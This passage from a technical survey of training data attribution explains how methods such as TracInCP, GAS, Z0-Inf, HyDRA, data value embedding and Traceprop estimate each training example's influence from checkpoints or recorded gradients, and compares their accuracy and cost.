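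Ranking training instances by their TracInCP self-influence identified far more of the wrong labels than influence functions or representer points did. Influence functions estimate leave-one-out influence from the final model and its Hessian, and representer points use the last layer to split a prediction into contributions from training instances. Correcting the labels found with TracInCP also improved test accuracy more. Weighting all checkpoints equally gave similar results, even though the learning rate had dropped a thousandfold during training.

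These results are weaker evidence for TracInCP than they look, because self-influence depends only on the length of an instance's own gradients. A method could get similar results and still be poor at linking a training instance to a different test instance.

The experiments on handwritten digits are more relevant. First-order estimates closely matched real changes in loss, which supports the first-order expansion, but only for single steps of a small network. To test the use of checkpoints, Pruthi and colleagues compared TracInCP with step-by-step first-order TracIn on 100 test digits. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed with TracIn better than the last checkpoint did, and adding checkpoints improved the agreement. Checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling fast did better than the same number of evenly spaced ones. Late in training the loss is nearly flat, so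 the gradients are small and contribute little.

This approach may be less suitable for larger models. *Z0-Inf* (Kokhlikyan, Chaudhuri and Mahloujifar, 2025) used the gradient at one checkpoint to predict the change in loss by the next, and found that the predictions were less accurate for larger models. Predicting the change between checkpoints is harder than predicting the effect of a single step, but it is a fair test of TracInCP, which uses the gradients at one checkpoint for a whole interval of training.

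Kokhlikyan and colleagues also adjusted TracIn for the Adam optimizer, which made little or no difference in their experiments.

### Choosing checkpoints without the test instance

In an appendix, Pruthi and colleagues advise saving checkpoints where the loss is falling steadily, and more often where it is falling faster. They suggest avoiding the very beginning of training, when the loss fluctuates, and the period after the model has converged. The loss on the test instance presumably matters most here, and Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey summarises the advice that way. If the test instance is unknown during training, nobody can track its loss to decide when to save checkpoints.

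The obvious substitute is the loss on a validation set. FG-Trac, the system described in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), selects three checkpoints at which the validation loss has fallen substantially. This requires no knowledge of later test instances, but the average loss may hardly move when a model learns something narrow late in training. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the checkpoint from pass 30 was better for finding mislabelled deer and frogs, while the one from pass 150 was better for trucks. Pruthi and colleagues think the network learned different classes at different times.

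Hoogland (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, gives another reason to worry about gaps between checkpoints. Neural networks learn in stages, and the influence of one example on another can peak sharply at the transition between two stages or change sign. Hoogland predicted this from theory and observed it in a toy model and in language models. If the peak falls between two checkpoints, TracInCP will miss it.

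A developer has to choose which checkpoints to save before the test instance is known. The safest choice is to save as many as storage allows, with more of them where the validation loss is falling fast. Later, an investigator with the test instance can compute its loss at every saved checkpoint, which takes one forward pass each, and then compute the training gradients, which take much more compute, only around the largest falls in that loss.

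Researchers choose checkpoints in very different ways. Captum is a software library that explains models' predictions, and its *Tutorial for TracInCP method* gives a rule of thumb of at least five checkpoints, either evenly spaced or from passes through the data where the loss fell a lot. Vary and colleagues use evenly spaced checkpoints, for example five from 20 passes. The experiments in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) use checkpoints from the last ten passes, which Pruthi and colleagues would expect to be the least informative.

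Some papers use only the final checkpoint, including *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) and *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025). The formula then reduces to a dot product of two gradients at the final model, with no information about the course of training. Pruthi and colleagues warned that this could give noisy results, so a poor score for "TracIn" in a comparison of methods may depend on how many checkpoints were used.

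### Caching the training gradients

Scoring one test instance takes $k$ test gradients and $nk$ training gradients. The training gradients don't depend on the test instance, so a developer can compute them once in advance and reuse them for every test instance.

Pruthi and colleagues describe how to turn this into a fast search. For each training instance, join the gradients from all the checkpoints end to end into one long vector, and do the same for the test instance:

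$$u_i = \big(\eta_{t_1}\nabla L(z_i;\theta_{t_1}),\ \dots,\ \eta_{t_k}\nabla L(z_i;\theta_{t_k})\big), \qquad v = \big(\nabla L(z_{te};\theta_{t_1}),\ \dots,\ \nabla L(z_{te};\theta_{t_k})\big)$$

The dot product $u_i\cdot v$ is exactly the TracInCP score, so the most influential training instances are those whose vectors $u_i$ have the largest dot products with $v$. Nearest-neighbour libraries find these vectors quickly by organising the stored vectors in advance, so that a query examines only a small fraction of them.

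Full gradients are usually too long to store for every training instance. Pruthi and colleagues shorten them by random projection. They multiply each gradient by a random $d \times p$ matrix, whose entries have mean 0 and variance $1/d$, to get a gradient sketch of length $d$. On average, the dot product of two sketches equals that of the original gradients, and the random error shrinks as $d$ grows. For a classifier trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, they used three checkpoints and sketches of the last-layer gradients, each 1,472 numbers long.

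Captum's tutorial includes timings for a small network and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, again with last-layer gradients. Without caching, it took 1.11 minutes to find the most helpful and most harmful training images for four test images. With caching, preparation took 4.98 minutes and the same query then took 0.01 minutes. At those speeds, caching takes less total time from the fifth query of this size. The two methods returned different images, although the tutorial describes both sets as reasonable.

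The search returns only the top-ranked training examples, but some questions are about a whole group, such as all the articles from one publisher. For these, a developer can sum the group's vectors $u_i$ in advance. The dot product of that sum with $v$ is the group's total score, because TracInCP scores are additive.

Using only last-layer gradients saves much time and storage, but it can hide influential training instances. Hammoudeh and Lowd report in their survey that some data-poisoning attacks are easy to see in a network's last layer and others only in its first, even with the same network and dataset. A developer who caches only last-layer gradients can compute those for other layers later if the checkpoints and training data still exist.

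Captum's tutorial also misleadingly describes the score as roughly how much higher the test loss would be if the developer removed the training instance and retrained the model. That difference in loss is leave-one-out influence. Some methods, such as SOURCE, use checkpoints to estimate it, but TracInCP does not.

### Why confidently predicted instances score low

In their work on data poisoning, Hammoudeh and Lowd designed an experiment to be unrealistically easy. They trained networks to distinguish frogs from airplanes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros classified handwritten zeros almost at random, while networks trained with them always classified handwritten zeros as airplanes, so the 150 images were clearly responsible.

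They then used several influence methods to rank the training images by their influence on a new handwritten zero. TracInCP did best, but none of the methods consistently placed the added zeros among the top five, and influence functions ranked images of frogs highest.

The cause is what Hammoudeh and Lowd call the low-loss penalty. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss has two factors:

$$\nabla L(z;\theta) = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}$$

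Here $a$ is the model's raw output and $\ell$ is the loss as a function of that output. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the size of the first factor is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct label. If $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.999, the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.001, and the gradient is 500 times smaller for the same second factor. Zeros look very different from frogs, so the networks learned them quickly, and the loss on zeros was generally several orders of magnitude lower than the loss on the photographs.

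When the loss on an instance is already low, its small gradient is accurate, because another step on it would change the model very little. But the loss on the zeros became low because training on some of them lowered the loss on the others. Most of this influence occurred early in training, and a checkpoint saved afterwards gives only the small gradients that remain.

Hammoudeh and Lowd respond by dividing every gradient by its length. Applied to TracInCP, this gives a score they call gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

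$$I_{\text{GAS}}(z_i,z_{te}) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \eta_{t_j}\, \frac{\nabla L(z_i;\theta_{t_j})\cdot\nabla L(z_{te};\theta_{t_j})}{\lVert\nabla L(z_i;\theta_{t_j})\rVert\ \lVert\nabla L(z_{te};\theta_{t_j})\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it depends only on their directions. Dividing by the length of the test gradient also prevents a checkpoint with an unusually large test gradient from dominating the sum.

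In the experiment with the zeros, dividing by length improved every method, raising the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how high the zeros ranked, by up to 25 times. GAS performed best overall. It also identified almost perfectly the 50 poisoned sentences that a published attack hid among about 67,000 ordinary ones used to train a language model.

The advantage also held on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, without any attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the training images that each method ranked highest for a particular test image, then retrained the model 20 times. On average, removing the images chosen by the renormalised scores caused at least as many errors on the test image as removing those chosen by the original scores.

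Gradient length is very unevenly distributed across a network's layers. In the image classifier that Hammoudeh and Lowd studied, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length. They therefore also tried dividing each layer's gradient by its own length, and this method performed best for all but the largest removals.

GAS no longer estimates the fall in test loss, because it treats a step that barely moved the model like one that moved it a long way. It seems the better choice for finding a group of related instances behind a prediction, but it is harder to justify for dividing credit in proportion to the change each instance caused.

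Language models have the same problem within a single document. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. In one task, the facts were about made-up functions that always return the same value. For a fact stated in $N$ documents, they measured the share of those documents that ranked in the top $N$. For TracIn, that share stayed below 0.35.

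The trained model often confidently predicts the tokens that state a fact, so their gradients are small, and averaging over the whole document dilutes them further. Dividing the document's gradient by its length, as GAS does, doesn't help, because it leaves the proportions between tokens unchanged. Yu and colleagues remove the factor $1-p$ from each token's gradient by replacing the cross-entropy loss $-\log p$ with $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. They then average only the ten highest token scores in each document. With both changes, a layer-by-layer version of TracIn found nearly all the right documents in the task with made-up functions, but it did less well on a second task with invented rules for sorting objects.

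A plain keyword search also did well on both tasks, so finding these documents didn't require gradients. In a stronger test, Yu and colleagues removed the documents ranked highest for an existing benchmark of factual knowledge and retrained the model. Accuracy dropped by 7% when the ranking used the plain dot product of gradients and by 23% when it included both changes, which suggests that the new ranking was better at finding documents the model had relied on.

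### Estimating influence from losses alone

Z0-Inf, by Kokhlikyan and colleagues at Meta, is a zeroth-order method, meaning that it uses values of the loss but no gradients or other derivatives. It needs only the checkpoints and the loss on each instance at each checkpoint.

Suppose that the parameters move from $\theta_a$ at one checkpoint to $\theta_b$ at another. The two losses on an instance $z$ reveal the average slope of its loss along the line between them, and Z0-Inf uses this in place of the gradient:

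$$\hat g(z) = \frac{L(z;\theta_b)-L(z;\theta_a)}{\lVert\theta_b-\theta_a\rVert^2}\,(\theta_b-\theta_a)$$

The dot product of two such estimates, one for a training instance and one for the test instance, simplifies to

$$\hat g(z_i)\cdot\hat g(z_{te}) = \frac{\big(L(z_i;\theta_b)-L(z_i;\theta_a)\big)\big(L(z_{te};\theta_b)-L(z_{te};\theta_a)\big)}{\lVert\theta_b-\theta_a\rVert^2}$$

This is positive if both losses fell or both rose, and large if both changed a lot. To make the estimate less noisy, Kokhlikyan and colleagues average $\hat g$ over the four nearest checkpoints. They then sum the dot products over all checkpoints, as in TracInCP.

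A developer can record the training losses during training or compute them afterwards, storing one number per instance per checkpoint. A later query then needs only a forward pass on the test instance at each checkpoint and a little arithmetic. Self-influence can be computed even more simply as the variance of an instance's loss across the checkpoints.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested Z0-Inf on Llama 3.1 8B, which they fine-tuned separately on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500, and on Dolly, a collection of instructions. To get reference values, they trained 100 models on random 70% samples of each dataset. Z0-Inf's self-influence estimates agreed with the reference values better than TracIn's did, and took roughly a tenth of the time and memory. Estimates from LoGra, a fast version of influence functions, had almost no correlation with the reference values. On small image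 classifiers and a linear model, Z0-Inf had no clear advantage in accuracy.

The correlations for influence on other instances were all much lower than for self-influence. When only the five or ten most influential training examples were considered, Z0-Inf beat TracIn on Dolly and MATH-500 and was slightly worse on GSM8K. The linear datamodeling score on GSM8K was 0.009 for Z0-Inf, 0.0003 for TracIn and −0.003 for LoGra, so none of them predicted the retrained models to any useful degree. Part of the problem was that the reference values also agreed poorly with each other when Kokhlikyan and colleagues computed them separately from two halves of the 100 models.

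The losses probably also contain limited information. If a model learns a grammar rule and a multiplication trick between the same two checkpoints, the losses on both kinds of example fall together, and Z0-Inf concludes that the examples influence each other. Gradients could distinguish the two, because they can point in different directions even when the losses fall at the same time. More checkpoints would help Z0-Inf only if the model learned the two at slightly different times.

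## Recording training gradients during the run

To compute influence from checkpoints, an investigator must calculate a gradient for every training instance at every checkpoint. The training program already processed those instances once, at the parameters where they changed the model, and then discarded their gradients. If the program records the gradients instead, a developer can do most of the computation before anyone has a test instance.

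TracIn influence requires the test gradient at every earlier set of parameters, so recorded training gradients aren't enough to compute it. Leave-one-out influence requires the test gradient only at the final parameters, along with the matrix $J$, which describes how those parameters respond to the weight of each training instance. HyDRA and data value embedding both approximate the columns of $J$, and Traceprop stores something close to them.

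### HyDRA

The exact recursion for $J$ requires a product with the Hessian for every training instance at every step. *HyDRA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) omits the Hessian, which makes the recursion much faster to compute. HyDRA stands for "hypergradient data relevance analysis". A hypergradient is the derivative of a training run's outcome with respect to something set before the run, here the weight of one training instance.

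Chen and colleagues include weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step by an amount that depends on a constant $\lambda$. The full recursion is then

$$J_t^{(i)} = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,J_{t-1}^{(i)} - \eta_t H_t\,J_{t-1}^{(i)} - \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta_{t-1})$$

where the program omits the last term if $z_i$ is not in the minibatch. The fast version also omits the middle term. What remains is a running total of the instance's own gradients, each multiplied by the learning rate and slowly shrunk by weight decay. If the optimizer uses momentum, the program keeps a second vector for each instance, which tracks how the momentum responds to the instance's weight.

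Without weight decay or momentum, the fast HyDRA score is

$$I_{\text{HyDRA}}(z_i,z_{te}) = \nabla L(z_{te};\theta_T)\cdot\sum_{t:\,z_i\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta_{t-1})$$

Hammoudeh and Lowd point out in their survey that this differs from first-order TracIn only in where it evaluates the test gradient, although the two methods were designed to estimate different kinds of influence. HyDRA always uses the final parameters $\theta_T$, while TracIn uses $\theta_{t-1}$, the parameters before each step.

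HyDRA uses the test gradient from the end of training for every step, so it can add up the training gradients before the test instance exists. A later query then requires one test gradient and $n$ dot products. The disadvantage is that HyDRA ignores the test instance's gradients from earlier in training, which may have pointed in a different direction.

Chen and colleagues tested how much omitting the Hessian matters on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, using a network with 61,706 parameters. They tracked 500 training images using the recursion with and without the Hessian. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.986 and differed in sign for 1.4% of the images. Scores from influence functions, which use only the finished model, had a correlation of 0.820 with those from the full recursion and differed in sign for 13%. Because the reference values came from the full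 recursion rather than retraining, the experiment shows that the Hessian made little difference to this network's scores, but not that either version predicts the effect of removing an image.

With a slightly bigger network and 20,000 tracked images, leaving out the Hessian cut the time for one pass through the data from about 49 hours to 3 minutes.

Chen and colleagues also give theoretical bounds on the error, but these are not much help. With a constant learning rate, the error is at most $CM/\lambda$, where $C$ is the largest curvature of the loss and $M$ is the largest size that $J^{(i)}$ itself can reach. In their Fashion-MNIST experiments $\lambda$ was 0.00002, so unless the curvature is tiny, the bound allows errors thousands of times larger than the quantity HyDRA estimates. A second theorem states that the error vanishes if the learning rate falls exponentially. This seems to be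 wrong, because such a learning rate soon brings both the parameters and the running totals to a near standstill, and any error from the early steps remains. (The proof assumes that $(1-\eta_t\lambda)^t$ goes to 0, but it goes to 1 when $\eta_t$ shrinks exponentially.)

Chen and colleagues tested HyDRA on data cleaning. They gave 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, discarded the 80% of images with the lowest HyDRA scores and retrained. Accuracy was 72%, compared with 42% when they used influence functions and 31% when they discarded nothing. In the same test on Fashion-MNIST, with half the labels randomised, discarding half the images lowered accuracy very slightly. The scores measured influence on a whole test set, which is an easier target than a single prediction.

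The main obstacle to using HyDRA on larger models is memory. For every training instance it tracks, HyDRA stores one vector as long as the parameter vector, or two with momentum. For the 20,000 images above, one vector per image takes about 14 gigabytes in total. For the smallest GPT-2, one vector would take half a gigabyte per training text. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a developer can instead process the training instances one at a time after training, but this requires the parameters from every training step.

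*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* proposes a related method that tracks the effect of each training example over a short stretch of training and stores the resulting change in the parameters. Queries then need only forward passes, because the dot product of a test gradient with a stored vector is the slope of the test loss in that vector's direction, and we can estimate that slope by comparing the loss at two nearby parameter settings.

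### What leaving out the curvature does to a score

The earlier two-step example shows what the Hessian term contributes. The step on A moves the parameter from 0 to 1, and the step on B moves it back to 0.5. If the test label is 1, the test gradient at the final parameter is −0.5.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First-order TracIn | 1 | 0 |
| Fast HyDRA, without the Hessian | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Full recursion, with the Hessian | 0.25 | −0.25 |
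| Retraining without the instance | 0.375 | −0.125 |

The step on A raised the parameter by 1. Fast HyDRA multiplies that increase by the slope of the test loss and gives A a score of 0.5. But the step on B then undid half of A's effect, because the gradient on B is larger when the parameter is further from B's label of 0. The parameter ended at 0.5, and without A it would have ended at 0. The Hessian term accounts for this reduction in A's effect and halves A's score to 0.25.

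That is still below the true value of 0.375, although the full recursion gives the exact change in the parameter. The remaining error arises because the slope of the test loss is −0.5 at the final parameter but −1 at 0. The average slope between these points is −0.75, and 0.75 times the parameter change of 0.5 is 0.375. A method that takes the test gradient only at the final model cannot account for this change in slope.

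Both estimates for A are wrong by 0.125, but this is a coincidence of removing half of a tiny dataset. If a developer lowered A's weight by a tenth instead, the test loss would rise by 0.02625. The full recursion predicts 0.025, and fast HyDRA predicts 0.05, nearly twice the true value. The smaller change is probably more typical, because a single instance is a small part of a large training set.

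### Data value embedding

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* introduces data value embedding, which keeps a version of the curvature term at a manageable cost. Its target is trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence, the effect of removing an instance from a single step. For an instance used at step $s$, the embedding is

$$E_s(z_i) = \frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\,(I-\eta_T H_T)\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta_{s-1})$$

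The right-hand end of the formula is the change that $z_i$ made to the parameters at step $s$. Each factor $(I-\eta_t H_t)$ carries that change through one later step. The influence on a test instance is $\nabla L(z_{te};\theta_T)\cdot E_s(z_i)$. If the program used $z_i$ at several steps, the sum of its embeddings is minus column $i$ of $J$. Without weight decay, Fast HyDRA amounts to replacing every factor with the identity matrix.

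The Hessians are too large to compute, so the method approximates each one from the gradients of the minibatch:

$$H_t \approx \frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{z\in B_t}\nabla L(z;\theta_{t-1})\,\nabla L(z;\theta_{t-1})^\top$$

The paper derives this for cross-entropy loss and calls it the generalised Gauss-Newton approximation. With this approximation, the whole calculation needs only training gradients and has three stages.

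When a training step uses an instance, the program records a sketch of that instance's gradient. Like In-Run Data Shapley, it uses each layer's vectors $a_i$ and $b_i$ instead of building the full gradient. It multiplies each vector by a small random matrix and takes the outer product of the two results as a sketch of the layer's gradient. A separate process can write the sketches to disk while training continues.

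After training, a second program goes through the recorded steps from last to first. It starts with a matrix $M$ of zeros. Writing $g$ for the recorded gradient of an instance $z$ in minibatch $B_t$, the program computes the embedding of each instance and then updates the matrix:

$$E_t(z) = \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\,(g - Mg), \qquad M \leftarrow M + \sum_{z\in B_t} E_t(z)\,g^\top$$

In the two-step example, the program begins with B, whose gradient was 1. Since $M$ is 0, B's embedding is $0.5\times1=0.5$, and $M$ becomes 0.5. A's gradient was −2, so its embedding is $0.5\times(-2+1)=-0.5$. This stage requires neither the model nor a test instance.

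When a test instance arrives, the investigator computes its gradient at the final model, sketches it with the same random matrices and takes the dot product of the sketch with every stored embedding. For test label 1 the gradient is −0.5, so A scores 0.25 and B scores −0.25, the same as with the exact Hessian. The scores match only because B's squared gradient equals the true curvature of 1. If B's label had been 0.5, its gradient would have been 0.5 and the approximate curvature 0.25 instead of 1. More generally, an instance the model already predicts perfectly has a gradient of zero and adds nothing to the approximate curvature, even if the real curvature is high.

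The term $Mg$ is large when later training instances had gradients similar to $g$, and it then reduces the instance's influence. For example, if a language model trains on a text about quantum computing and then on many similar texts, the first one matters less to the final model, because the model would have learned much the same thing from the others.

For large models, the program treats the layers as independent, so it keeps a separate small matrix $M$ for each one. It can also divide the run into segments, process them in parallel and combine the results. This also gives the influence of each instance on intermediate checkpoints, not only on the final model.

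### Storage and speed compared with LoGra

The researchers compared data value embedding with LoGra, a fast version of influence functions, on Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters. They trained the model on 1% of the Pile. Data value embedding stored 171 gigabytes and LoGra 170. The amounts are close because both methods keep a vector of the same length for every training example. *LoRIF*, a 2026 paper on scaling up attribution, likewise says that the methods it classes as projection-based influence functions require a "full projected-gradient store for all training examples".

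Data value embedding prepared its stored vectors much faster than LoGra, processing 667.5 training instances per second on one A100 GPU, compared with 41.6 for LoGra. LoGra has to recompute every training instance's gradient at the final model, which takes about as long as another pass of training. Data value embedding's backward recursion uses only short recorded vectors, and it needed 0.84 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 63.6 for LoGra. Once the vectors were ready, both methods answered queries at the same speed.

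The figure of 667.5 seems to cover only the work after training. The researchers argue that recording adds no delay because the program can write to disk in the background, but the comparison doesn't measure how much recording slowed training.

### Tests against retraining

To check accuracy, the researchers trained small networks on a tenth of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They picked 100 training images at random and retrained without each one, keeping the minibatch order unchanged. They removed the image only from the last pass through the data in one version of the test, and from every pass in the other.

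With a simple two-layer network, estimates from data value embedding correlated strongly with the measured effects of removal after both 3 and 10 passes, while those from influence functions had almost no correlation after 10. With a small convolutional network, data value embedding's rank correlation was 0.818 for removal from the last pass and 0.682 for removal from all ten. The correlation for all ten is probably lower because the effects of the earlier removals passed through many more training steps.

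These results are good, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers used plain gradient descent and, at least for the two-layer network, full gradients without sketching, whereas their language models used AdamW and sketches. They list the mismatch with Adam as a limitation but consider gradient descent an effective substitute for it.

Deng and colleagues later measured how much this substitute loses. They trained models with AdamW and compared two sets of scores with the measured effects of removing an instance from one step. One set came from the gradient-descent formula of data value embedding, the other from a formula they derived for AdamW. The rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried were:

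| Model and training data | Learning rate | Gradient-descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW formula was better in every case, and on the two language models it raised the correlation by 74% to 102%. But the accuracy of both formulas depended heavily on the learning rate, and at the highest rate neither was much use for the convolutional network.

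Accuracy also depended on how many steps remained after the removal. For instances from the last few steps, the AdamW formula ranked the members of a minibatch almost perfectly, even at high learning rates. The first-order approximation makes a small error at each step, and these errors accumulate until the end of the run. This is worrying for pretraining, where an instance from early in the run may have hundreds of thousands of steps after it. Such cases are hard to check because every measurement requires repeating most of the run.

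### Influence early and late in a run

The embeddings give different scores to identical texts that the model read at different times, so they can show when training data has the most influence. On Pythia-410M, data from roughly the first 2,000 steps had a very high influence on the final model. After that, influence was much lower for data from the early and middle part of training, then rose gradually towards the end.

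The researchers attribute the early peak to the large gradients at the start of training. The middle period is low because its data had ordinary gradients and many later steps diluted their effect. The details are open to doubt because the formula assumes plain gradient descent, while the run used AdamW. An experiment gives the pattern some independent support. The researchers chose training batches whose gradients resembled those of a validation batch, and doing this only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from doing it throughout.

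### Traceprop

Nautival focuses on the overhead of recording. Traceprop is software that attaches to a model's linear layers during training. As each layer runs forwards and backwards, Traceprop copies the vectors $a$ and $b$ for each token, projects them with small random matrices and sums their outer products to get a sketch for each training example. It keeps the sketches in GPU memory and transfers them all at the end of the run, so it doesn't interrupt training at every step. It doesn't change how the model or the optimizer works.

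Traceprop also collects curvature statistics. For each layer, it adds up two small matrices over the run, one from the projected $a$ vectors and one from the projected $b$ vectors. These form a compressed version of K-FAC, a standard approximation that represents a layer's curvature with two matrices instead of one much larger one. For each query, Traceprop uses the inverses of these matrices to give less weight to directions in which training gradients are generally large. Otherwise, patterns shared by nearly all examples would dominate the dot products.

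Traceprop uses curvature differently from data value embedding. It pools its statistics over the whole run, so they can't show how the steps after a particular example changed that example's effect.

Nautival measured the extra training time when fine-tuning Pythia-1B with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Traceprop added 2.6%, about two-thirds of it for the curvature statistics. LogIX, the software for LoGra, added 10.7% when Nautival ran it during training in its fastest configuration. (LogIX's default configuration needs a separate pass to collect statistics and added 148%.) On Pythia-6.9B, Traceprop added 11.3% and LogIX added 27.0%.

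It isn't clear why Traceprop's overhead was so much higher on the larger model. The two experiments also used different numerical precision, so model size may not be the only reason. Nautival tried processing layers of the same shape together, which made the recording code 1.42 times faster in isolation but hardly changed the total time. All these runs were LoRA fine-tunes on a single GPU, and the overhead for full pretraining across many GPUs could be quite different.

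Traceprop used fewer resources than LogIX but was about as accurate on a small transformer trained from scratch. Their linear datamodeling scores were 0.641 and 0.639, a difference well within the margin of error. Without the curvature statistics, Traceprop's score fell to 0.586, so the statistics seem worth the additional time. On a larger model, the test was too noisy to tell the methods apart.

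Nautival also compared gradients recorded during training with gradients computed afterwards at the final model. Both came from the same fine-tuning run, in which GPT-2 learned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The recorded gradients scored higher than the final-model gradients, both with plain dot products (0.087 versus 0.031) and with the TRAK estimator (0.174 versus 0.097). This is consistent with the course of training containing useful information, but the differences were about the size of the uncertainty, and Nautival does not count them as evidence that recording is more accurate.

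### Choices that a developer cannot revise after training

After training, an investigator with a record of gradients can still choose any test instance, replace its loss with another measure of the model's behaviour, or add up the stored vectors of a publisher's articles to score them as a group. They can also divide each sketch by its norm, much as GAS does with full gradients. Other decisions take effect when training starts, and later calculations on the record cannot change them.

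Recording gradients requires choosing which layers to record. The language-model experiments with data value embedding covered only linear layers, and Traceprop's LoRA experiments covered only the small matrices that LoRA adds. If an attacker's examples mainly affect a layer that the program did not record, the stored sketches may not show the effect. Recording fewer layers saves time. When Nautival recorded only the last block of layers and left out the curvature statistics, training slowed by about 1% or less on four models. The type of layer also matters, because Traceprop's method for separating individual gradients fails with batch normalisation, which mixes information between the examples in a minibatch.

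The developer also can't lengthen the sketches after the run if they turn out to be too short. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, compute sketches during the backward pass with a different technique, TensorSketch. For a GPT-2 model with 135 million parameters, the sketches use about 1,000 times less memory than full gradients. The typical error in their estimates shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$ for sketches of length $m$, so halving the error takes four times the storage. The developer must also keep the random matrices, or the seed that generated them, because the test gradient has to go through the same projection.

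Errors from sketching matter most when gradients are nearly unrelated. Nautival calculates that sketches of length 4,096 preserve the dot products among 100,000 gradients to within 21%. This means an absolute error of up to 0.21, because the underlying theorem concerns gradients scaled to length 1. A typical error is around 0.016, which could still hide a true dot product of 0.01.

Adam rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, while a sketch mixes the coordinates together, so a developer can't apply Adam's rescaling to a finished sketch. A developer who wants scores that account for it has to decide in advance, and either rescale the gradients before sketching them or save what is needed to recompute them. The formula Deng and colleagues derived uses both of Adam's running averages at every step. Each is as long as the parameter vector, so storing both for the smallest GPT-2 would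 take about a gigabyte per step.

Another choice is how finely to divide the record. A sketch of a whole document contains the sum of its tokens' gradients, so an investigator can't later pick out the ten highest-scoring tokens, as Yu and colleagues do. Similarly, adding up an instance's gradients over several passes, as fast HyDRA does, loses the separate steps that data value embedding needs for its backward recursion.

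If the developer saved checkpoints but recorded no gradients, an investigator can still compute a rougher version of data value embedding. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* suggests treating the interval between two checkpoints as a single training step. The investigator computes each training instance's gradient at the first checkpoint saved after the program used that instance, then runs the backward recursion on those gradients. The same approach can supply gradients for a layer missing from the original record, but only at the saved checkpoints.

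## Repeating the training run after the test instance arrives

A developer who can rerun the training program does not have to store every intermediate model. After the test instance arrives, the program can recompute the parameters at every step, including the steps between checkpoints, which TracInCP only roughly approximates. This saves storage but takes more compute.

The easiest way to use a second run is to score the training data during the run. The test instance is now known before the first step, so In-Run Data Shapley can produce first-order TracIn scores for roughly the compute of one ordinary training run. Leave-one-out influence is harder to compute because it depends on how each training instance affected all the later steps. For a single test instance, the efficient approach is to go through the run backwards from the final model.

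### What an exact replay requires

A replay repeats the original run step by step and has to arrive at the same parameters. It needs the same initial parameters, the same training data in the same minibatches and order, and the same settings, such as the learning rate at each step. It must also repeat every random choice. Many training programs randomly crop or flip images, or switch off random parts of the network, so the developer has to keep the random seeds.

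Starting from a checkpoint also requires the optimizer's state at that step. For Adam, this state includes the running averages $m_t$ and $v_t$, which make a checkpoint three times as large as the parameters alone.

Even with all this, two runs may differ slightly because computers round numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, starting with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting 100 million and then adding 1 gives 1. GPUs often add up the parts of a gradient in an order that varies from run to run. An exact replay therefore requires software settings that fix the order, and usually the same type of hardware.

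Deng and colleagues treat these rounding effects separately from other attribution errors because rounding effects remain even when researchers obtain reference values by retraining. In their experiments, the effects were small compared with the total error, but they may matter more in a long run across thousands of GPUs. If a replay restarts from each saved checkpoint, differences accumulate only until the next one. The developer can also compare the replayed parameters with the next checkpoint to see whether the replay was exact.

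### Going backwards through the steps

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, used a backward calculation to find harmful training data. They estimated SGD-influence, their term for how the final parameters would change if the run skipped one training instance but was otherwise identical, including the minibatch order.

During training, their program stores the parameters, the learning rate and the list of instances in the minibatch at every step. When the test instance arrives, the program computes its gradient at the final model and carries this vector back through the run:

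$$u_T = \nabla L(z_{te};\theta_T), \qquad u_{t-1} = (I-\eta_t H_t)\,u_t$$

The vector $u_t$ describes how the final test loss would respond to a small shift in the parameters just after step $t$. At each step, the program takes the dot product of $u_t$ with the gradient of every instance in the minibatch and adds the result to that instance's score:

$$I(z_i,z_{te}) \approx \sum_{t:\,z_i\in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta_{t-1})\cdot u_t$$

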